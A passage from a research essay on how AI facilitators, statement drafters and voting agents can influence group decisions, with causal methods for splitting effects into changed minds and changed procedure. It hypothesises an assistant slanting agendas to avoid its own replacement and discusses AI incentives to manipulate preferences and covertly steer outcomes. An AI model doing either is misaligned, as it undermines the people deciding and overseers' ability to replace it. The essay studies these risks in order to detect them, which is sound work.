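|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% |

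Groups with the AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, but did not choose Eldoron more often. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant (p = 0.42). With about 70 groups per condition, this is not strong evidence that the AI had no effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between having the AI facilitator and having none runs from 23 percentage points fewer correct choices to 7 points more.

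Groups did not weigh facts evenly, which may explain why more facts did not help. If each group had added up the good and bad facts its members mentioned, 60 percent of the unfacilitated groups and 63 percent of the AI-facilitated ones would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria, the early favourite, were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the other cities. The AI changed the discussion without detectably changing the decision, much as some persuasion experiments changed beliefs without detectably changing behaviour.

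Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a different result with 414 people. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university job. A facilitator based on GPT-5 checked the chat every ten seconds and, after each new message, scored how helpful each of three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It intervened only if the best score was above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others each member received private ones.

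Without a facilitator, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent). With either form of facilitation, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5 percent). The facilitator did not know the candidates' qualities or which one was best, so it could not have deliberately led people to the right answer.

The result is harder to interpret because this measure counts a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, and their members sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate. Participants earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate. The facilitator may have helped people find the right answer, or it may have persuaded a lone dissenter to join a majority that already had it. In the second case, a majority vote would have produced the same decision without the facilitator.

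Some evidence suggests that information sharing improved too. Groups that saw the facilitator's messages together mentioned 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unfacilitated groups. Groups whose members received private messages mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, but they were correct just as often.

The tasks and facilitators differed in ways that could explain why only one facilitator seemed to improve decisions. In the city task, every member started with the same wrong favourite, so the group began with an apparent consensus. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and disagreement gave them a reason to compare information. The second facilitator used a newer model, chose when to speak, and argued against early agreement.

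Developers can also train facilitators on measures that don't depend on which option wins. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed a facilitator that wrote and revised its own rules after studying earlier conversations. It spoke about 25 percent less often than facilitators that followed the researchers' instructions, and participants reported less friction. In one task, groups had to choose a charity together, and success was measured by whether they agreed. A facilitator that led every group to the same charity would have scored as well on that measure as one that led them to different charities.

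### How the Habermas Machine writes a group's statement

A facilitator influences what people say to each other, while an AI system that drafts the group's statement also influences what they can choose. The best-studied example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain in experiments with 5,734 people, mostly in groups of about five. It works as follows:

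1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group one or more of the winners.
5. Members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the one that comes first. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

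Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were participants rather than professionals, with some training and a bonus for writing popular statements.

#### The weight of minorities

To test whether the machine's statements left out minority views, Tessler and colleagues used another model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with a proposal. On average, 29 percent of a group was in the minority. With the majority's average position set to 0 and the minority's to 1, the first statements were at about 0.29, in proportion to the minority's size. After members criticised them, the revised statements were at about 0.36, which gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

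These are averages, so the minority's view may still have disappeared in some groups. The measure is also imprecise, since its estimates of people's positions from their written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings.

Participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. On average, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, while groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change. The machine's process therefore changed what people thought as well as producing a statement for them.

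Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused this. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further towards the majority (p = 0.37). A similar test in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people also found no significant link between the statements' slant and the direction opinions moved. This is some evidence against steering, but an imprecise measure of slant makes a real link harder to detect. Comparing groups would also miss a slant that was the same in all of them. In the assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 percent. This may have come from people considering one another's arguments, but the test cannot rule out a shared slant.

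#### Three places where bias could enter

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), discuss its weak points. They separate how it drafts statements, how it predicts each person's ranking, and the rule it uses to combine the rankings.

Drafting the statements gives the first model a form of agenda control. Suppose the committee of five uses the machine, and the first model writes 32 statements in favour of A, none of which concedes anything to the two members who prefer B. Even if the second model predicts every member's ranking correctly and the system combines the rankings fairly, a statement for A will win. The original system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the drafts cover the range of opinions. Members can object in their criticisms, but they can only rank statements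 that the system has written and selected.

An error in predicting rankings is more like a badly designed ballot, because it can record votes that people would not have cast. This may happen if the second model misunderstands people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The third step is the easiest to inspect because it follows a fixed rule, but somebody has to choose that rule. A rule that gives minorities more weight may select a different statement from the same rankings.

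### AI systems that vote for people

In the Habermas Machine, people still write their own opinions and rank some of the statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents can do both while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions when it judges its notes are sufficient. It then writes an opinion for the user and ranks the statements agents have proposed. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

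The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Average similarity within a discussion was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

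Low and colleagues suspect that the model falls back on its own tendencies when it lacks information about a user. If so, the agents could change an outcome without changing anyone's mind, because the system would count views that users do not hold. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and users who took the time to be interviewed may have had more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users really agreed. Researchers could test this by asking users to rank the statements themselves and checking whether a different one wins.

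#### A test of strategic voting

An AI voter could also affect the result by voting strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well models do this. Each model is given a preference ranking, the ballots of four other voters, and the voting rules, including how ties are broken. It then casts the fifth ballot. With at most five candidates, there are no more than 120 possible ranked ballots, so a program can try them all and find every one that would produce a better result than a sincere vote.

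For example, suppose the model's assigned ranking is A, then B, then C, and the candidate with the most first places wins. Two of the other voters put B first and two put C first, and C wins ties. If the model votes sincerely for A, C wins. If it puts B first, B wins by three votes to two, which is a better result under its ranking. Two of the six possible ballots put B first, so a model that picked a ballot at random would succeed a third of the time.

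The benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules. In half of them the model can gain by voting strategically, and in the other half it cannot. It can receive instructions to vote sincerely, to get the best result, to remember the civic importance of honesty, or to act as an expert in voting theory. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed the study for four models, which would produce 9,600 responses, but their paper reports no results for language models. It gives only the scores of three simple strategies:

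| Strategy | Finds a better result when one exists | Votes insincerely when there is nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote sincerely | 0% | 0% |
| Pick a ballot at random | 22% | 93% |
| Check every ballot | 100% | 0% |

A model that succeeded in 22 percent of the winnable elections would have done no better than chance, and the second column would help show whether it was guessing. The success rate of random ballots varies by voting rule, from 13 percent with Borda voting (which gives points for each place in a ranking) to 30 percent with instant-runoff voting.

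A high score would show that a model can calculate a useful vote when it knows everybody else's ballot, which real voters rarely do. It would not show that the model votes strategically without being told to, or that it steers groups towards outcomes it prefers. The benchmark assigns the model its preferences. A model that votes strategically for a user may also be doing what the user wants.

### Instructions, bias or the model's own aims

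An AI system that runs part of a process could steer the result because somebody told it to, because of a bias nobody intended, or because it has an aim of its own. Any of these could lower a charity's share by the same amount, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the system does under other conditions.

AI systems can pursue a covert goal in conversation when instructed to, as in Google DeepMind's nine experiments. The facilitation studies above did not test whether an AI facilitator can steer a group on instruction, because their facilitators were told to help the group talk or agree, not to favour an option. Such steering is very likely possible, since Levine and Plott steered their flying club's decision with an agenda alone. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign facilitators to favour one charity or another and compare the allocations.

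The charity experiment provides the most direct evidence of unintended bias in a study of people, but it needs a repeat in which the researchers name in advance the charities whose shares they expect to change. The bias may have arisen because the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent, rather than because the model favored certain charities. Its direction would then depend on what participants suggested, and a participant who understood this could propose an extreme division early and let the facilitator repeat it. In the experiment described at the start, language models chose different ways to combine fixed preferences, which shows that models can also affect a result through the rule they pick.

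None of the studies in this section shows a model steering a decision towards its own aims. Evidence of this would have to include a model that favoured the same result across different groups and tasks without being told to, and that changed its methods when one stopped working. Researchers could look for this by giving the model a stake in the decision. Suppose the committee of five is deciding whether to keep or replace its AI assistant, and the assistant drafts the agenda. The researchers could compare its agendas with those it drafts when the committee is deciding whether to replace some other system. If the agendas favoured keeping the existing system more often when that system was the assistant itself, the model might still only have learned to favour its developer's products, one of the patterns that DarkBench measures. The researchers would therefore also have to vary whether the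 replacement came from the same developer.

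## How can an effect be divided between changed minds and a changed procedure?

To divide an effect between changed minds and a changed procedure, an evaluator needs to know how the group would have decided in four cases: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. The combined effect of the two changes may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and the evaluator can assign that difference to one or the other only by convention. The evaluator can observe only one of the four cases in a real group. Experiments and recounts can be used to work out the other three, but much less reliably when the procedure itself affects what people think.

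### Four cases

Suppose many similar committees vote on the same proposal. An AI assistant changes the members' views in some committees, alters the procedure in others, and does both or neither in the rest. These are invented chances that the proposal passes:

| | Original procedure | Altered procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Influenced views | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the two-input model, O = F(V, P), the rows are two values of V and the columns are two values of P. The assistant's total effect is 0.50, the difference between 0.80 and 0.30. Changing views alone adds 0.10, and changing the procedure alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both change, and statisticians call it the interaction:

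0.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.20

An evaluator who compared committees that had the full influence with committees that had none would learn the total effect but not how much of it came from changed minds and how much from a changed procedure.

One way to assign the interaction is to imagine the changes happening one after the other. Whichever comes second then gets all of it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and dates from 1953, averages over the possible orders:

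| Order | Credit to views | Credit to procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Views change first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Procedure changes first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Giving each change half the interaction produces the same answer. Climate scientists had used both methods to divide warming among causes such as carbon dioxide and methane, and suspected that the two always agree. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) showed that they agree for any number of causes, because both calculate the Shapley value.

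The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, the shares add up to the total effect. Second, a change that never makes a difference gets no share. Third, two changes that always make the same difference get equal shares. Fourth, if the evaluator adds two outcomes together, each change's share of the sum equals its shares of the two outcomes added together. These conditions are reasonable, but an evaluator could choose others. Jansma separates decomposition, which finds the individual effects and the interaction, from attribution, which assigns the whole effect to the individual causes. The four chances determine the decomposition, but the attribution also depends on the rule.

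### When neither change works alone

Three of nine committee members back a proposal that needs a majority of those voting to pass. An assistant could persuade one opponent, exclude two other opponents from the vote, or do both.

| | All nine vote | Two opponents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | 3 to 6, fails | 3 to 4, fails |
| One opponent persuaded | 4 to 5, fails | 4 to 3, passes |

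Here the whole effect comes from the interaction between the persuasion and the exclusions. The persuasion would not have changed the result under the normal rules, and the exclusions would not have changed it given what members originally thought. Separate studies of each would correctly find this, but adding their findings together would wrongly suggest that the assistant had no effect.

The interaction can also be negative. In the committee of five that favours A by 3 to 2, B wins if one A supporter is persuaded to switch or if two B supporters are added. If both changes are made, B still wins, by 5 to 2. Each change alone has an effect of 1, and the two together also have an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

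The Shapley split is half and half in both committees, but the committees call for different safeguards. Preventing either change would have preserved the original result in the committee of nine, while the committee of five would have needed both prevented. An evaluator should therefore publish all four cases along with any split.

The four cases also show how much each safeguard would help. In the first example, blocking persuasion would lower the chance of passing from 0.80 to 0.50, and protecting the procedure would lower it to 0.40. These reductions of 0.30 and 0.40 add up to more than the total effect because either safeguard would also remove the interaction. They are a better basis than the Shapley shares for choosing between safeguards.

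The shares also depend on how the evaluator counts the changes. In the committee of nine, the two exclusions could count as separate changes. The proposal passes only if the assistant makes all three changes, since persuading one opponent and excluding only one other gives a 4 to 4 tie. Each change then gets a third of the credit, so the share for changed minds falls from a half to a third, although the assistant did the same things. The evaluator should settle the list of changes before seeing the results, so that they can't choose a list that gives the answer they want.

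The calculation gets harder as the number of changes grows, because *n* changes have 2ⁿ combinations. Jansma illustrates this with a climate model and 14 causes, which required 16,384 runs. The causes acting alone accounted for 77 percent of the amount and duration of warming above 2°C by 2100, and interactions between them for the other 23 percent. A method that needs fewer runs is to pick random orders for making the changes and average over those orders. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, but 20 random orders require at most 182 of them. This could be useful when an AI agent makes many small changes to a procedure.

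### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians study the same problem in causal mediation analysis. They divide a treatment's effect into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. If the treatment is the assistant's influence and the mediator is the members' views, the effect through changed views is indirect and the effect through the changed procedure is direct.

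*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses hiring discrimination as an example. An applicant's sex might affect the decision indirectly, because men and women have different qualifications, or directly, because the employer prefers one sex. A discrimination case concerns only the direct effect, so the court has to ask what the employer would have done if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else had been the same.

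"Everything else the same" can mean two things. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level it would have without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its "natural" direct effect is zero. If we give the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the drug works, so its "controlled" direct effect is not zero.

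Excluding two opponents from the committee of nine works like the drug. The exclusions don't change the outcome if members hold the views they would have held without the assistant, but they turn a 4 to 5 defeat into a 4 to 3 victory if there are four supporters. To claim that a procedural change "had no effect by itself," we therefore have to specify which views we are holding fixed.

There are also two standard ways to divide a total effect into natural effects. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) note in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that the two ways generally give different results when the treatment and the mediator interact. In the first example, one assigns 0.10 to the belief route and the other assigns 0.30, as do the two orders in the earlier table. Two careful analysts could therefore attribute 20 percent or 60 percent of the same effect to changed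 minds.

#### Assumptions in plain words

Natural effects depend on a case that nobody can observe, such as a group that goes through the altered procedure with the views it would have held if the assistant had left it alone. Observing this directly would require testing the same people twice, once with the influence and once without, and the first test could affect the second. Researchers usually estimate the missing case from other groups instead, which requires four assumptions:

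1. A given set of views leads to the same decision whether an experimenter produced those views or they arose naturally.
2. Among similar groups, every relevant combination of views and treatment has some chance of occurring.
3. No unmeasured factor affects both which groups receive the influence and what they think or decide. None affects both what they think and what they decide, either.
4. What a group would decide with given views under the influence is unrelated to the views it would have held without it, once the analysis allows for measured differences between groups.

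Assigning the assistant to groups at random satisfies the first part of assumption 3, but not the second. Some committees might have a forceful member who both persuades colleagues to favour the proposal and gets it past a hostile chair. An analyst who did not measure this would attribute some of the effect of that member's skill with the chair to changed views. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* criticises the common practice of measuring a mediator and putting it into a regression alongside the treatment, for relying on implausible assumptions. It recommends using experimental design to study mediation instead.

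Assumption 4 concerns two situations that can't both happen to the same group, so no ordinary experiment can check it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which the assumption fails even though the treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

### When beliefs respond to the procedure

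Suppose an assistant cuts a committee's discussion from an hour to five minutes. This can affect the decision directly, because nobody has time to draft an amendment. It can also affect members' views, because opponents have less time to make their case. The shorter discussion is then a common cause of the members' views and the decision.

This breaks assumption 4, even if researchers measure the length of the discussion. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that, in most settings, researchers cannot determine natural direct and indirect effects if the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even with more data of the same kind.

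The first three assumptions can fail as well. After a rushed discussion, members might give the same answers as after a long one but hold them less firmly, so the same recorded views would lead to different decisions. If the assistant removes an option before anyone has discussed it, there may be no groups under that procedure whose members came to support that option. Unless the evaluator records how the discussion changed, that change becomes an unmeasured cause of both views and decisions.

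Such effects are probably common in discussions. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, for example, people sent fewer messages when an AI facilitator was present. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews mathematical models in which people's opinions move towards those of the people they interact with. In some, an outsider influences opinions directly, and in others the outsider changes only who interacts with whom.

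An assistant that divides a committee into discussion groups might put each wavering member with two supporters and leave the firm opponents to talk to each other. The assistant has not argued for anything, but the outcome changes because members change their minds, so the effect belongs to the belief route. An evaluator who classified effects by what the assistant did would call the same effect procedural. Both classifications are defensible, but a report that mixes them will count some effects twice or miss them.

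#### Two ways around the missing case

Researchers can avoid assumption 4 by estimating "interventional" effects, which use views drawn at random from groups that did not receive the influence, instead of the views this particular group would have held without it. Nabi and Benkeser point out that such a random draw rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would do. The draw is easier to carry out for votes, because an evaluator can take the ballots of an uninfluenced group and count them under the altered rules. The result describes what tends to happen across groups, but doesn't explain why any one committee decided as it did.

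To define "separable" effects, researchers split the treatment into two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only in other ways. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that researchers who can apply the two components separately need no assumption about incompatible situations. They still need other assumptions about how the components work. According to Nabi and Benkeser, such a split may be reasonable in some vaccine trials, where one ingredient produces immunity and another produces side effects, but is more contentious elsewhere.

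AI assistants are fairly easy to split this way. A developer can let one copy talk to members without access to the agenda or the membership list, and give another copy that access without letting it talk. But if an option disappears from the agenda, members may assume the chair considers it hopeless and stop supporting it. The experiment would still correctly measure the effects of talking and of administrative access, but these would no longer match the effects of changed minds and a changed procedure.

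If none of the assumptions is credible, an evaluator can report the range of answers consistent with the data. Nabi and Benkeser warn that such ranges can be wide.

### Training AI systems not to change preferences

AI researchers have used the same mathematics to study when a system has an incentive to change what people want. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show causes and effects, some points represent the system's decisions, and others represent what its training rewards. *Agent Incentives* (2021) helped establish this method. A system has an incentive to control something if that thing lies on a path from the system's decisions to its reward and influencing it would increase the reward.

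*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends posts. Its recommendations affect the user's state of mind, which affects how much reward the system can get later. If it is trained to maximize total reward over time, it has an incentive to make the user easier to please. It may not do so, because it may lack the data or ability to find that strategy.

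Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive by rewarding the system only for effects that do not pass through preferences, which they call a "delicate" part of the environment. In their simplest demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified agent receives rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

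They also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

For group decisions, a method that protects only preferences would still reward an assistant for changing the procedure. Suppose developers trained the assistant in the first example to make the proposal pass, but held members' views at their original values when calculating its reward. Persuading members would not increase the reward, but altering the procedure would still raise the chance of passing by 0.20. The developers would have to treat the procedure as delicate too, and define it broadly. If they protected only the membership list, the assistant would have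 no incentive to remove an opponent but could still call the vote while one was ill.

Drawing the diagram is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that it is often unclear which variables to include, and that preferences, beliefs and the AI system itself may not have clean boundaries. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects their method needs, for the same reason that a changed discussion was a problem above. Researchers can get the missing assumptions from a simulation, but not from a real committee. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the use of related diagrams to define honest, deceptive and manipulative AI systems.

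### A test protocol

Existing tests provide some of what an evaluator would need. Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs and actions, although only for individuals. A test that could divide a group effect between the two routes would need six steps:

1. Write down the reference procedure, meaning the procedure that will serve as the standard of comparison. It should specify who votes, on which options, in what order, and how the votes count.
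2. Assign whole groups at random to four kinds of assistant: one that is neutral, one that can only persuade, one that can only alter the procedure, and one that can do both.
3. Ask everyone privately, before and after the meeting, to rank all the options and to estimate what the others want. Include anyone the assistant might add or exclude.
4. Log every procedural step, including invitations, changes to the options or their wording, the order of votes, deadlines, defaults, summaries, ballots and the final count.
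5. Recount the recorded views under the reference procedure. Also count the views of the neutral groups under the altered procedure.
6. Repeat the test with groups whose preferences the researchers have fixed by payment.

The neutral groups are necessary because people change their minds during meetings anyway. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating every departure from a person's initial state as harm, since many changes are beneficial. Farquhar and colleagues compare three baselines, which have rough equivalents in a committee:

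| Baseline for preferences | Equivalent in a committee |
|---|---|
| They stay as they were at the start | Members' answers before the meeting |
| They follow a rule for how preferences normally develop | A forecast based on earlier meetings |
| They develop as they would under a trusted default policy | Answers from groups with a neutral assistant |

They consider the last of these the most principled. It does require a decision about which assistant counts as neutral.

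#### What the recount adds

Researchers can count the same views under two procedures and compare the results. In the committee of nine, a survey after the meeting would find four supporters and five opponents, but the official result was 4 to 3 because two opponents were excluded. If all nine had voted according to their views after the meeting, the proposal would have failed. It would also have failed if the seven who voted had kept their earlier views. An evaluator who surveyed only those seven could not have done the nine-member count.

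The recount needs an assumption about whether people would vote sincerely or strategically under the other rules. It also covers only the parts of the procedure that come after people have formed their views, such as the membership list, the order of votes and the counting rule, so it cannot measure the effect of too short a discussion.

#### What the payment groups add

Payment fixes people's preferences but not their votes, so researchers can see how people really vote at each step. Researchers should test both the original and the influenced views, because the effect of changing the procedure can depend on which views people hold. In the first example, the change adds 0.20 under the original views and 0.40 under the influenced ones, so paying groups to hold only one set of views would show only one of these effects.

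The payment groups also provide a check on the assistant that can only talk. That assistant can't change which result pays a member most, so if it still changes decisions, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by misleading members about which option pays them more or how the others intend to vote.

#### How many groups?

Suppose the true chances are those in the first example and the evaluator tests 100 groups of each of the four kinds. A 95 percent confidence interval would typically run from about 0.02 to 0.38 for the interaction and from about 0.11 to 0.29 for the Shapley share of changed views. With five people in each group, this test takes 2,000 participants, not counting the payment groups. Recounts can reduce the number of participants needed because they compare two results from the same group, which removes much of the variation between groups.

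### What could go wrong?

#### Asking changes the answers

People who have told a researcher that they prefer A may defend A more firmly in the meeting. An evaluator can check for this by skipping the first survey for a random half of the groups and comparing their decisions with the other half's. Asking people afterwards whether the assistant influenced them is less reliable. Carroll and colleagues note that the question can prompt people to say yes, and that people may not understand what the system did.

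The same group could also decide twice, under different procedures. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, calls this a crossover design and lists two assumptions behind it. Holding the mediator fixed must have no effect of its own, and the first experiment must not affect the second. Committees will often violate the second assumption, because after one vote members know more about what the others want, which can help them resist a manipulated agenda.

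#### The process may create the views

Some members have no view until the discussion starts, so there is nothing to record beforehand. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that an AI system that learns and adapts to people's preferences also changes them. A member who backs A in a straw poll just to get the discussion moving might likewise come to prefer A.

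Surveys should therefore let people say that they have no preference. The evaluator can then do the recount twice, counting these people first as supporters and then as opponents. If four members support a proposal, three oppose it and two have no preference, the recounts give 6 to 3 in favour and 5 to 4 against, so they can't show what the group would have decided. If six support it and one opposes it, the two members with no preference can't change the outcome.

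#### The group is the unit

People who deliberate together affect one another, so 100 committees of five provide 100 independent decisions, not 500. Averages across individuals can also hide how support is distributed across committees, which affects the outcome. If three members of every committee favour A, A wins every time. If 60 percent of committees favour A unanimously and the rest oppose it unanimously, A wins 60 percent of the time. Average support is 60 percent in both cases. Evaluators who use views from the neutral groups should therefore keep each group whole instead of mixing individuals from different groups.

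#### No reference procedure is neutral

In the three-voter cycle, each of the three possible voting orders produces a different winner when people vote sincerely. Whether an assistant changed the outcome by picking an order therefore depends on which order its choice is compared with. Comparisons with simulated electoral maps have a similar problem.

The group's own written rules are a reasonable default for the reference procedure, since members knew about them in advance. But those rules may already favour one side, or may not cover the step that the assistant changed. Few committees, for example, have a rule about who speaks first. An evaluator can reduce the problem by naming several plausible procedures before the test and publishing a recount under each. The choice of reference hardly matters if the assistant's result differs from all of the recounts. If it differs from only some, the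 evaluator has to judge which procedure the group should have used, because this cannot be determined from the data.

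## When is influence over a procedure harmful?

Influence over a procedure is most clearly harmful when somebody breaks a rule the group agreed on, deceives people about how the decision works, or uses a position of trust to get a result they want for themselves. Affecting the result does not by itself make the influence harmful, because every group decision needs an agenda and a way of counting votes, and whoever chooses them affects the result, even with good intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether "manipulation" is the right word for such influence, but an evaluator can measure it without settling that question.

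### Is there a group will to subvert?

In the three-voter cycle, each order of voting produces a different winner, so a chair can't choose a neutral one. Riker used this kind of reasoning to defend the agenda at the flying club. According to *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), he argued that its designer "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda" and that it would be odd to expect people to act against themselves. Levine and Plott made a related argument about the word "subversion", reasoning that an agenda has nothing to subvert if a group has no preference apart from the procedure.

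The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a theorem that gives this argument much of its force. He asked which rules can turn people's individual rankings of some options into a ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
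- **Social ordering.** The result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B, and not on where they put C.

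Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and two people. Majority votes between pairs of options fail because they can produce a cycle. The Borda count never produces a cycle but violates independence. Suppose the committee of five adds an option C. Three members rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two B supporters move C to second place, B beats A by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

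Riker concluded that describing democracy as government by the will of the people makes no sense. The idea became so influential that Mackie called the view of democracy as arbitrary and meaningless the main intellectual trend in American political science in *Democracy Defended*. Mackie replied, in part, that independence is not a reasonable requirement. In the Borda example, moving C above A might show that the two members dislike A more than before, which a group might want to take into account. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. Dowding partly sides with Arrow in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, arguing that interpretation and prediction require independence.

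Mackie's other reply was factual. According to Ingham (2013), the main response to Riker has been to challenge the premise about how such paradoxes work out in practice. Election records mostly support this challenge. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a rare exception.

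Condorcet winners are less common outside public elections. Only about 74 percent of the 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank* had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers sports results and city rankings, found one in 86 percent of its elections overall but in 37 percent of the city rankings. Ties explain some of the shortfall, since in another 8 percent of all its elections an option tied with at least one other and lost to none. A committee choosing among many options may be more like these polls than like a council election, so an evaluator should check for a Condorcet winner in each case.

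### Where the argument fails

Levine and Plott's argument is much weaker when a Condorcet winner exists. In the earlier example of a divided question, A was the Condorcet winner, but the chair obtained B by making the committee vote on A first. "Subversion" has a fairly clear meaning here, because a majority preferred A to B and the chair prevented the committee from choosing between them directly. According to Palfrey, a Condorcet winner also lost at the flying club.

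Even so, a group may want an option other than the Condorcet winner. After the two B supporters move C up in the Borda example, A still beats both other options in pairwise votes, but it is now the last choice of two members. B is nobody's last choice, so a committee that cares about compromise could reasonably choose B. The complaint about subversion is therefore strongest in groups that normally decide by majority vote.

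When somebody breaks an agreed rule, the complaint doesn't depend on a group will. Suppose the three voters in the cycle agree to draw the order of their votes by lot, and the chair fakes the draw to get C. Each voter had a right to an honest draw, even though none had a right to a particular result. The example also answers Riker's point about acting against oneself, because a chair who can't find a neutral agenda can still draw lots, let the members choose the order, or tell them where each vote will lead.

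The fact that some agenda is unavoidable doesn't justify every reason for choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives an analogous case. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just before it closes, making the rival late for the interview.

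Arrow's theorem also can't be used to defend changing who votes or what they vote on, because it takes the voters and the options as given. With only two options, majority voting meets all five of Arrow's conditions. The committee of five has a clear majority for A, which becomes a clear majority for B when the two newcomers join. The dispute is about who should belong to the committee, which the theorem does not address. Riker extended his defence to gerrymandering, but Noggle objects that even if no map is uniquely correct, some maps can be more legitimate than others.

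### Five standards for procedural harm

People who object to a procedural tactic may appeal to any of several standards. The three cases below show how these standards differ. In each case, the person responsible broke no law or written rule.

- **Agenda.** A chair who wants B asks the committee to vote first on whether to adopt A, and doesn't explain why.
- **Dilution.** Legislators from party Y openly draw the map that puts two X supporters in each of the three districts, so that X wins no seats with 40 percent of the vote.
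- **Framing.** An official who prefers the certain disease programme describes both programmes to a committee only by how many people they would save.

| Is it harmful if the standard is... | Agenda | Dilution | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about the procedure? | Only if the chair hides or misstates where the vote leads | No | Only if the official presents the wording as neutral |
| Breach of an agreed rule? | No | No | No |
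| Unequal influence? | Yes, between chair and members | Yes between parties, no between individual voters | Yes, between official and members |
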